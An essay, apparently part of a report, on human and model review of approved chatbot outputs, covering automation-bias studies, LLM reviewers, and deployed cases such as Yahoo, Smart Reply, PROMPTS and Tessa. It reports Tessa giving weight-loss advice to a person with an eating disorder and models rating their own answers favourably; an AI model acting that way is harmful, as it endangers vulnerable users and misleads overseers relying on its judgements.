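If a language model drafts the messages or marks them as safe, reviewers may trust it too much, which is called automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error: following wrong advice and missing a problem the machine didn't flag.

People can become much less accurate reviewers when they see wrong suggestions that they believe came from an AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside such suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

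People trained to use AI critically can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 14 percentage points lower than the others after adjustment. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound recommendations, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. About 70% of the participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

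Help from a model can still improve decisions overall. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer questions about skin disease, then showed them a model's answer with citations. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

The citations made wrong advice harder to resist. Physicians who started with the right answer and then saw a wrong one from the model kept their own in 23 of 25 cases when no citation seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 when one did. These numbers are small, and the physicians themselves judged whether a citation supported the model's answer, so some may have seen support because the answer had already convinced them. The result is still a reason to be cautious about drafts that a model writes from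 approved sources.

Other evidence suggests less deference. In a real-world trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that physicians copied a model's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had received the assessments from the notes of those who hadn't. This makes wholesale copying unlikely, but it doesn't show whether the physicians would have caught a serious error.

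### Reviewing at leisure and under pressure

Reviewers who work in advance can take their time, look up a guideline and ask a colleague. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. To test the effect of time pressure, they set a time limit for half the images. The experts abandoned a correct first estimate after wrong AI advice about 7% of the time. Under the time limit, they didn't do this more often, but they relied more on the AI and their resulting errors were larger.

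Live reviewers, however, can learn from the user's own words the missing context that so often makes physicians disagree. Their mistakes also usually affect one person, while a mistake on an approved list can affect everyone in that state until somebody notices.

Fatigue can affect both kinds of review. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) mentions time pressure and burnout among Reddit's volunteer moderators, but it studies disputes between moderators and doesn't measure either. If fatigue makes the reviewer of the 200 harmful pairs miss 3% of the second hundred, instead of 1% throughout, the expected number of false approvals doubles from two to four, and the chance of at least one rises from 87% to 98%. Someone who has just approved fifty good drafts in a row may also read the next one less carefully.

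A clinic can measure its error rate by planting messages it knows are harmful. A reviewer would have to refuse about 300 of them without a mistake before the clinic could be 95% confident that she misses fewer than 1%. The planted messages also need to include difficult ones, or the measured error rate will be lower than the real one.

### Language models as reviewers

Language models don't get tired, and on many tasks they agree with experts about as well as experts agree with one another. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) found this level of agreement for rude posts on the social network Bluesky. The other studies in the table measured agreement with kappa.

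| Task | Experts with each other | Models with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct clinical answers (Philipp and colleagues) | 0.71 | 0.69 for the best model |
| Harmful chatbot behaviour (*EUDAIMONIA*) | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Giving in to patients (*SycoEval-EM*) | 0.94 | 0.94 and 0.96 |
| Feedback to students (*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*) | mostly above 0.4 | about 0.1 lower |
| Rude posts (*Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*) | 83–92% agreement | 84–91% agreement |

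The 0.71 figure for clinical answers comes from comparing each physician with the consensus of the others, which gives a higher number than comparing two physicians with each other.

Average agreement between reviewers can hide a consistent bias. Afrasyab deleted the second half of patients' last messages and had reviewers judge whether chatbots' replies were suitably cautious. Four AI reviewers passed between 66% and 84% of 50 replies, while two independent clinicians passed 52% and 70%. The sample was small, and many of the cuts fell in the middle of a word.

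In other studies, the models were stricter than clinicians. The models in *PatientAgentBench* (2026) gave lower safety scores than clinicians did. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), the most common disagreement was over replies that clinicians rated as best practice and the model rated as potentially very harmful. A clinic therefore has to test a model reviewer on the clinic's own messages to learn whether it is likely to be too strict or too lenient.

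Models also rarely indicate when they can't judge an output. Philipp and colleagues let reviewers abstain, and the physicians did so more often on difficult questions, but seven of the nine models abstained in at most about 0.5% of cases. Four of the five models that had also written answers rated their own answers more favourably than models from other families did, so a model is a poor choice to review a message it drafted.

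Running the same model again does not provide a second reviewer either. In the suicide-risk study, agreement between repeated runs of one model was 0.92 to 0.98, compared with 0.78 across four different models. Combining a person with a model probably gives more independent errors than using either twice, but only if the person decides before seeing the model's verdict. Otherwise automation bias makes the person's verdict depend on the model's. Alipour and colleagues found that language models struggled with the cases that had divided human moderators, which are the cases where a second opinion would be most useful.

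### Who should review

Experience makes reviewers more reliable, as the mammography experiment showed. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, adds that non-specialists and junior trainees accept wrong AI output more often, and that people defer more when an answer is hard to check. This is a reason to have specialists review messages about medicines. On Reddit, moderators who reversed a colleague's decision had served 51 days longer on average. But Alipour and colleagues treated the last decision as the correct one, so this may reflect seniority more than better judgement.

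Even experts can disagree about an output, and HealthBench lists risk tolerance and communication style among the reasons physicians do. When three clinicians answered the same patients in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), some pairs of clinicians wrote noticeably more similar replies than others. One reviewer may find a reminder that mentions the patient's grandchildren motivating, and another may think it relies on guilt. The list of approved outputs therefore reflects the values of whoever decides what goes on it. Retzlaff and colleagues argue that the usual account of reinforcement learning overlooks this kind of human input and the biases it carries.

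The people who receive the messages may also value different things. In the study of essay feedback, teachers gave similar average ratings to the comments that students had liked (4.12) and disliked (3.83), and the difference was not statistically significant. A clinic could ask pharmacists to judge whether a message is safe, and patients whether it is clear and respectful. Patients should be able to reject a message that they find demeaning, but the clinic shouldn't approve a message that the pharmacist considers unsafe just because patients like it.

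### Useful outputs that reviewers refuse

Reviewers can also exclude good outputs. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), researchers re-examined posts that Bluesky's moderation service had acted on and judged 83.7% unsafe, so the service had probably restricted about one in six unnecessarily. Reddit's bots also remove content unnecessarily. In disputed cases where a bot acted first and a person acted last, the person had usually restored something the bot had removed.

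Experts may be especially likely to reject a machine's work. Medical Economics reports that in roughly three quarters of studies on the subject, people overrode algorithmic advice even after learning that it was more accurate, and that the effect was strongest among highly trained experts. When reviewers wrongly reject a helpful message, the error tends to go unnoticed, because the intended recipients don't know that they missed anything.

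Adding reviewers means losing more good outputs if each reviewer has a veto. Suppose reviewers make errors independently and each wrongly refuses 5% of good outputs. If both of two reviewers must approve, the list loses almost 10% of them. The clinic could instead ask a third reviewer to settle disagreements, as Philipp and colleagues did with their tenth physician. The loss then falls to 0.7%, but the chance of a false approval among the 200 harmful pairs rises from 2% to 6%. The veto is probably worth the lost outputs for messages about tablets, but a third reviewer is probably the better choice for hints in a biology lesson.

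### Review procedures and their evidence

There is good evidence that human review removes many errors. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. It warns that omissions are especially hard to spot, because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing. Leaving the exception for a nearly due dose out of a message is an omission of this kind.

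Averaging ratings from more reviewers makes them more consistent, but it doesn't correct mistakes that the reviewers share. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), the average of six experienced tutors' ratings had a reliability of 0.81 for one set of conversations and 0.77 for another, where 1 is perfect. A single tutor's reliability would be about 0.4 by the standard formula.

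The evidence that written criteria help reviewers agree is mixed. The two tutors who judged machine-written lessons in *Automatic Large Language Models Creation of Interactive Learning Lessons* (2025) reached a kappa of 0.72 after training together on detailed criteria, but nobody rated the lessons without the criteria for comparison. In HealthBench, the wording of the criteria explained very little about which cases physicians disagreed on. Narrow questions seem more promising. For example, a clinic could ask reviewers whether a patient might read a message as an instruction to take an extra tablet, rather than whether the message is safe. However, someone has to think of each danger in advance.

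Two measures can reduce automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people rely less on a machine when they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested warnings in a randomised trial with 72 physicians. One group saw how accurate ChatGPT usually was, along with a traffic light for each case based on ratings from three other kinds of model. They scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. Because the trial tested both warnings together, we can't tell which one helped.

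Explanations do not reliably help people review outputs. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which visual explanations failed to remove the harm from biased advice. But the format of an explanation may matter. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports that radiologists relied on a model more appropriately when it set out its reasoning step by step, and were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when it listed possible diagnoses.

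Usage data can show which approvals most need a second review. Suppose a service has 20 states and 1,000 approved pairs, and its learner sends the message that has worked best so far nine times in ten. Re-reviewing the most-sent message in each state takes 20 decisions and covers at least 90% of what users receive. Choosing the most-sent messages overall would work less well, because rare but dangerous states such as dizziness might be left out. The second reviewer should be someone new who doesn't know that the message is already approved, though they may still miss the same mistakes as the first. The clinic could also call for a new review as soon as a message has been sent 500 times, so that a frequently sent mistake doesn't continue until the end of the month.

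Expiry dates deal with approvals that were right when reviewers made them but later became wrong, for example because a guideline or a clinic's phone number changed. If 2% of 500 approvals become wrong each year, about 30 will be wrong after three years, whereas yearly renewal keeps the number to about 10 at most. At a minute each, renewing them takes a little over eight hours a year, though reviewers may be tempted to renew everything without reading it. A pair that nobody renews should drop off the list, as long as the state keeps at least one current output.

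## Deployed services, incidents and legal rules

Companies have run services on outputs that people have approved since at least 2010, but few of those services learned from rewards. Of the ones described here, only Yahoo's news page involved reinforcement learning. The others are useful evidence because someone has to approve the outputs, match them to the right users and keep them up to date whether or not a learning system makes the final choice.

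### News articles picked by editors

Around 2010, Yahoo's front page had a panel that highlighted four news articles at a time. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010) reports that human editors maintained the pool these articles came from, which held about 20 articles at any moment and was refreshed every hour.

Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, designed a bandit to choose articles from this pool. The reward was 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. For each article, the bandit predicted the chance that the current reader would click. Like the program that chose among restrictions in the simulations by Mu and colleagues, it added a bonus for options with little data and picked the one with the highest total.

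Before each choice, the program received the set of articles available at that moment, which worked like an approved list. Editors could add or remove articles, and the program would continue with the new set. The list changed over time but was the same for every reader, which is reasonable for news but would be a bad way to handle messages about tablets.

Li and colleagues tested the bandit on more than 33 million recorded events. It earned 12.5% more clicks than a bandit that ignored differences between readers, and its advantage was larger when data was scarce. To collect such records, Yahoo had shown some of its visitors articles picked at random from the pool. The pool was the only limit on this exploration, which was acceptable because editors had chosen every article in it.

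However, the 12.5% comes from replaying old records, not from a live test of the new program. Editors can keep false stories out of the pool, but a learner rewarded for clicks will still favour the most sensational of the 20 headlines they approve.

### Three suggested replies to an email

In 2016, Google's email app Inbox suggested three short replies to some messages, and users could choose one with a single tap. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) describes the system, which used supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning. A neural network trained on real emails and their replies predicted what a person would write back.

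The network's most likely reply was sometimes unsuitable because it was badly spelled ("your the best!"), too familiar ("thanks hon!") or rude ("Leave me alone"). Kannan and colleagues considered restricting the vocabulary, but ordinary words can still form offensive sentences. They instead built a fixed set of good replies and let the network choose only from that set.

The researchers began with the few million sentences that occurred most often in anonymised emails. A program reduced these to standard forms, so that different ways of thanking someone for an update counted as one. The researchers then defined about 100 groups of replies by meaning, such as "thanks" and "sounds good", and gave each group three to five examples. Another program applied these labels to replies that shared words and phrases with the examples. It then drew 100 replies that still had no label, treated them as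 possible new groups and ran again, repeating these steps until no new groups appeared. Finally, human raters judged whether the highest-scoring replies in each group belonged there.

The raters therefore checked what a reply meant, not which emails it would suit. One of the hand-made groups was "i love you", which could suit an email from a husband but not one from a manager. The set was the same for every email, so the network had to match the reply to the situation.

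Two other features made mistakes less likely to matter. A separate network screened emails, and only about 11% received suggestions. This screening was partly meant to exclude sensitive topics and open-ended questions. More importantly, nothing was sent until the user, who could read the email, picked a reply, whereas a patient who receives an automatic text about tablets doesn't have that protection.

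An early form of the mask for language models restricted the network to approved replies. To save time, the program followed only the most promising beginnings of replies at each step. It found the same best reply as a full search 93% of the time when it followed 16 beginnings, and 99% of the time when it followed 128.

On a typical day, Smart Reply made about 12,900 different suggestions, and people used 4,115 of them. Kannan and colleagues conclude that a set of five or ten stock replies would have been far too small. With its larger set, Smart Reply helped write 10% of all replies sent from the mobile app.

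The researchers also added rules about which replies could appear together, which a mask can't control. The system never showed two suggestions with the same meaning. Because the network tended to rank refusals low, users would often have seen three acceptances, so if the best candidates included a yes but no refusal, the system replaced the third suggestion with a refusal. When the researchers switched off the rules for variety, users clicked on suggestions about 7.5% less often.

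### Answering pregnant women by text

PROMPTS is a free text service for pregnant women and new mothers in Kenya. It began by accident when Jacaranda Health, a non-profit, sent appointment reminders and women wrote back with questions. NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026) reports that the service now receives 15,000 questions a day.

The service's first AI version, introduced in 2019, sent prewritten replies and sorted messages by urgency, according to Alramamneh in *Technology in support of maternity*. In 2024, Jacaranda completed a new version built on a language model that can write Swahili. The published descriptions mention a system that sorts messages and a model that answers them, but not a reinforcement learner.

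Messages to Jacaranda Health's service that mention danger signs, such as bleeding or reduced movement of the baby, go straight to a nurse, who can look up the woman's earlier questions and phone her. This applies to about 7% of messages, or roughly 1,050 a day. Common questions get an automatic answer, according to the organisation's own description, *PROMPTS*. NPR reports that a team of 18 nurses monitors the service around the clock and audits the quality of its answers.

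The nurses can't be approving every answer before it goes out, and most women almost certainly receive their answer before any nurse has seen it. Hamilton's *AI Meets Motherhood to Bridge the Information Gap in Africa* reports that AI handles about 70% of questions on its own. At 15,000 questions a day, that is 10,500 automatic answers, or about 580 per nurse. Reading them at a minute each would take every nurse nearly ten hours a day, on top of the questions they answer themselves.

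The safety of the service therefore depends on the sorting. Jacaranda's technology director told Hamilton that the model identifies the type and urgency of a question with 90–93% accuracy. At the current volume, it would misclassify between 1,050 and 1,500 messages a day. Many of these errors must be harmless, such as filing a question about breastfeeding under nutrition. The most important number is how many urgent messages the model labels as routine, and the accuracy figure doesn't show this.

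Alramamneh also reports Jacaranda's estimate that the program makes errors in 30% of cases, and says that a person takes over when a woman isn't satisfied with the reply. This can miss errors, because a woman may be satisfied with a wrong reply. A member of the support team remembered a woman, seven months pregnant, who had been bleeding heavily for three days and thought it was normal. Someone in her position would have no reason to question a reassuring answer.

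A large trial tested PROMPTS before it included the language model. Vatsa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women*, randomly assigned 40 health facilities to invite women to join the service or not, and surveyed the women in 2021 and 2022. Women from the facilities that offered it scored slightly higher (0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations) on knowledge, preparation for birth, routine care, newborn care and the content of care after birth.

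The trial found no significant effect on whether women sought care for danger signs, which is where a text service could save lives. It tested the reminders, information messages and helpdesk together, and relied on what women reported. It can't show how accurate the replies were then or are now.

### Tessa's prewritten replies

Tessa was a chatbot for preventing eating disorders. Researchers wrote its conversations with funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, and X2AI, a company later renamed Cass, supplied the software. Tessa took women through eight conversations on subjects such as exercise and critical comments. It answered them from a script and did not use reinforcement learning.

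The script seems to have helped. *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) describes a trial with 700 women at high risk, half of whom were put on a waiting list. Concern about weight and shape fell more among the women who used Tessa, by 0.20 standard deviations after three months and 0.19 after six. Their odds of remaining free of an eating disorder were about twice as high at both points. Tessa made no difference to depression, anxiety or how far women had adopted the ideal of being thin. Since the women on the waiting list got nothing, the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from Tessa's particular replies.

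In *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022) reviewed Tessa's logs from 2,409 users, who had written 52,129 comments. They repeatedly found replies that were kind and sensible in themselves but wrong for the person who received them.

For example, Tessa asked users to name a few things that made them feel good about themselves. One user answered that she hated her appearance and had no friends or achievements. Tessa replied, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" When it asked users to describe when they had felt best about their bodies, one recalled being underweight and seeing her bones. Tessa called it "awesome" that she could recognise a moment of confidence. Another user's goal for healthy eating was "Don't eat", and Tessa told her to give herself a pat on the back.

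People had written each of these replies with a cooperative user in mind. In effect, they had approved the replies for the state "has answered the question", which did not distinguish a proud answer from a desperate one.

The researchers fixed this partly by splitting the state, using software to classify each answer as positive, negative or unsure so that Tessa could send a different reply to each. They also replaced most of the praise with neutral sentences. Tessa would now respond to the user who planned not to eat by thanking her for thinking about the question. This reply no longer encouraged her, but it didn't address the danger.

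Tessa also raised false alarms. One user wrote that she would move on from negative talk because she was "only hurting myself with these conversations". The phrase set off a crisis module, which asked whether she had thought about taking her life. She said no, the conversation kept repeating itself, and she left. The module activated nine times during the study. Chan and colleagues kept it in case of a real crisis, but switched off other trigger phrases unrelated to the program.

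Reading the logs took at most 60 hours over six months, plus eight one-hour meetings. In the last few months, after many corrections, the team found only several minor errors in 26,305 lines of comments. But the logs contained more than 150,000 messages, so the reviewers spent less than a second and a half on each, on average. They had no written criteria, and nobody measured how often they agreed. At that speed, they would probably notice a message praising starvation but might miss subtler problems.

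*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that the chatbot Tessa was not truly rule-based, because it used AI to help choose its replies, and cites the "great qualities" exchange as evidence. The argument about how Tessa chose replies is fair, and Chan and colleagues themselves call Tessa a hybrid. But the exchange is poor evidence for it, because the problem was a fixed reply that ignored the user's answer, and part of the fix was to classify answers with AI.

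### The upgrade and the withdrawal

In 2022, Cass upgraded the software. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that the upgrade included a question-and-answer feature based on generative AI, so Tessa could write replies that nobody had approved. Chan and colleagues had warned that even a finished chatbot needs regular review, because any change can introduce faults. One of their own updates had left users unable to unsubscribe.

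NEDA then changed Tessa's role. In March 2023, its chief executive, Liz Thompson, told volunteers that the charity would close its telephone helpline and move towards AI-assisted technology, including Tessa. Nearly 70,000 people had contacted the helpline in the previous year, according to *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023). Tessa's designers had written it for women at risk of an eating disorder, and in their study they referred women who already had one to other help. Many people seeking the helpline would already have an eating disorder, so even Tessa's original script would have reached people it was not meant for.

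Yahoo Life's *An eating disorder chatbot was shut down after it sent 'harmful' advice* (2023) reports that traffic to Tessa rose by 600% after the announcement. One new visitor, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked how Tessa supported people with eating disorders. Tessa soon told her that she could lose one to two pounds a week, and advised her to eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and keep a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. A focus on losing weight can worsen an eating disorder, although a doctor might give the same advice to another patient.

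According to Morris, Maxwell said that NEDA at first called her account a lie on social media, then deleted the post after she sent screenshots. Alexis Conason, a psychologist, got similar answers when she tried the chatbot. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May 2023, less than 24 hours after receiving the screenshots.

The head of another eating disorders charity had already complained in October 2022, sending screenshots in which Tessa told her to choose "healthy" snacks such as fruit over crisps. Michigan Public reports that the two organisations and the original designers disagree about that episode and much else.

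| Question | NEDA or the designers | Cass |
|---|---|---|
| Had NEDA agreed to the generative feature? | NEDA: Cass never told it of the change, and it would not have approved | The change was part of NEDA's contract |
| Where did the advice about snacks come from? | The designers: not from their team or their original program | From prewritten text, not generative AI |
| Was there another incident in early 2023? | NEDA's chief executive didn't know which incident Cass meant | Yes, NEDA reported it and Cass dealt with it right away |

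Michigan Public quotes both sides but not the contract, so its report doesn't establish who authorised the upgrade. After Tessa was withdrawn, Thompson still described it to Yahoo Life as "a closed system". This is consistent with her claim that nobody had told NEDA about the change, but also with NEDA having signed a contract without understanding what the feature did.

If Cass is right in the dispute about snacks, Tessa sent a prewritten message that its designers deny writing, and neither side could cite a record of who had approved it. A list of approved outputs needs to record the author, reviewer and date for each output, and the states it is for.

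Even without knowing about the upgrade, NEDA could also have protected itself with a short program that compared each outgoing message with the charity's own copy of the approved texts and blocked any that didn't match. This would have stopped the dieting advice whatever the contract allowed. The charity would have had to run the check itself, because a vendor that can change the chatbot can also change a check built into it.

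Scripted chatbots for body image are still in use. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* evaluates the first six months of a rule-based chatbot and reports high satisfaction. Users who answered the survey also tended to report less anxiety and a better body image at the end of a session. The study was observational, and people who disliked the chatbot may have left before the survey.

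### A menu that was too rigid

Carnegie Mellon University's libraries deliberately moved from fixed answers to generated ones. In 2023, they introduced Ask Andy, a chatbot that answered common questions through menus. Haoyong Lan, a librarian who worked on it, found it "too rigid" because people couldn't ask questions in their own words, according to CMU Libraries' *Beyond the Chatbot* (2026). He led the development of its successor, ScottAI, which uses a language model to answer from the libraries' own pages. ScottAI opened in July 2025 and had 1,414 sessions in its first year.

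In February 2026, a user asked ScottAI whether the libraries offered an audiobook streaming service. It wrongly answered yes, and repeated the answer when the user questioned it. The model had found a 2019 library news article about the service and treated it as current.

The libraries had published the source themselves, and nothing suggests that it was wrong at the time. An expiry date would have helped, as it would with an approved message. Ask Andy's menu would also have given an outdated answer if nobody had updated it. But a menu has few enough answers that someone can check them in an afternoon, whereas ScottAI could draw on any old page its search found.

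Lan dealt with old information by connecting ScottAI to live systems, such as the library catalogue and the list of databases, but the model still has to choose which system to search. Librarians now test it with questions from their own subjects, and have found outdated pages on the website while doing so. They also write instructions for when it should ask a follow-up question. When a user wanted research on buildings by Charles M. Eastman, its first search returned a newspaper columnist called Charles M. Blow. Because this didn't match the request, ScottAI asked what the user meant and eventually directed them to a specialised index of architectural research.

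The change was probably sensible for a library. The user who asked about audiobooks lost a few minutes, and others found material that a menu would not have covered. However, the judgement that the menu was too rigid comes from the man who built its replacement, and he doesn't say how many people Ask Andy had failed to help. Tessa's designers had deliberately accepted the same rigidity because they thought AI was not ready for people with eating disorders.

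### How far case reports go

Tessa's logs show that a message can do harm even when people have written every word of it. Tessa's withdrawal shows that a software update can remove a limit on outputs while the organisation responsible still believes the limit is in place. One well-documented case is enough to show that either can happen.

Individual cases can't show how often bad replies occur. Maxwell published one conversation, and nobody has published the total number that Tessa held after the upgrade. Maxwell and Conason were also looking for faults, at a time when the closure of the helpline had put Tessa in the news. The scripted version has a long list of known bad replies mainly because seven people read its logs every month. The two lists are therefore better evidence of who was checking each version than of which version was safer per message.

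The causes are also hard to separate. Within about a year, Tessa got new software, a new audience and several times as many visitors. The software upgrade is the best explanation for the dieting advice, since the designers' script contained nothing like it. But if the advice about snacks was prewritten, someone had also added harmful text to the script, and removing the generative feature would not have stopped all the harmful advice.

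The favourable accounts have the opposite bias. Staff at Google and Yahoo wrote the papers about their own systems, and much of the information about PROMPTS comes from Jacaranda and its funders. An organisation is more likely to describe a service that works, and it can report only the mistakes it has noticed. ScottAI's wrong answer is known because a user objected and a librarian wrote about it, so dividing that one error by 1,414 sessions would give a meaningless error rate.

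The failures are good evidence about approval, matching and maintenance. None of them involved a system that was learning from rewards, so they provide no evidence about whether such a system would seek out the worst message on a list.

### Rules on human approval

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring a person's approval. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for administrative work and some other support, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own, detect emotions or communicate with clients as a therapist would. AI may draft recommendations and treatment plans only if the professional reviews and approves them. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

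Restricting a therapy chatbot to approved messages would probably not make it legal in Illinois. The state's ban on direct therapeutic communication has no evident exception for messages that a professional wrote or approved in advance. Therabot, which wrote its own replies while staff checked them, would probably be illegal there too. Tessa's original program might have qualified under a separate exemption for self-help and educational material that doesn't claim to be therapy. The law doesn't cover reminders to take diabetes tablets.

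The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has considered the same kind of chatbot but has so far done less. On 6 November 2025, its Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed devices that use generative AI to treat or diagnose mental illness. The FDA's briefing for the meeting, *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), states that the agency had authorised more than 1,200 devices with AI, none for mental health. Most mental health apps are offered to the public as wellness products that the FDA has not reviewed. The briefing states that it is for discussion and is not draft or final guidance.

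The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) lists the committee's advice on a hypothetical chatbot that a doctor prescribes to an adult with depression who has refused ordinary therapy. A health professional should fully evaluate the patient before prescribing the chatbot and agree on a plan in case symptoms get worse. Developers could add a one-tap button to call for help, and the prescriber should be able to see how the patient is using the device. These measures put a professional in charge of the patient's care but don't require anyone to approve the chatbot's individual replies.

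Some of the advice would also improve the evidence on approved outputs. Members thought that waiting lists might not be ideal for comparison, a criticism that applies to the trials of both Tessa and Therabot. They wanted researchers to count harmful events and cases that the device missed. They suggested that trials of a chatbot that works without a professional may need to show that it does as well as one with human involvement. They also warned against letting a product drift from its intended use, as happened when NEDA presented Tessa to people seeking a helpline. The advice does not bind the FDA or developers.

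The European Union's AI Act legally requires human oversight only for systems that it classes as high-risk. These include medical devices that need an outside assessment and some systems that evaluate students. The requirement was due to start in August 2026 for the student systems and in August 2027 for the medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. As of December 2026, the requirement does not yet apply to the medical devices on either timetable. It has applied to the student systems since August unless the postponement became law in time.

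The Act requires developers to design the system so that people can oversee it while it is in use, but it doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, guard against trusting it too much, disregard or reverse what it produces, and stop it. A list that reviewers approved last year would not be enough by itself, because nobody would be watching the system as it ran. If the diabetes service counted as high-risk, the clinic would also need someone who reads the logs and has the authority to switch it off.
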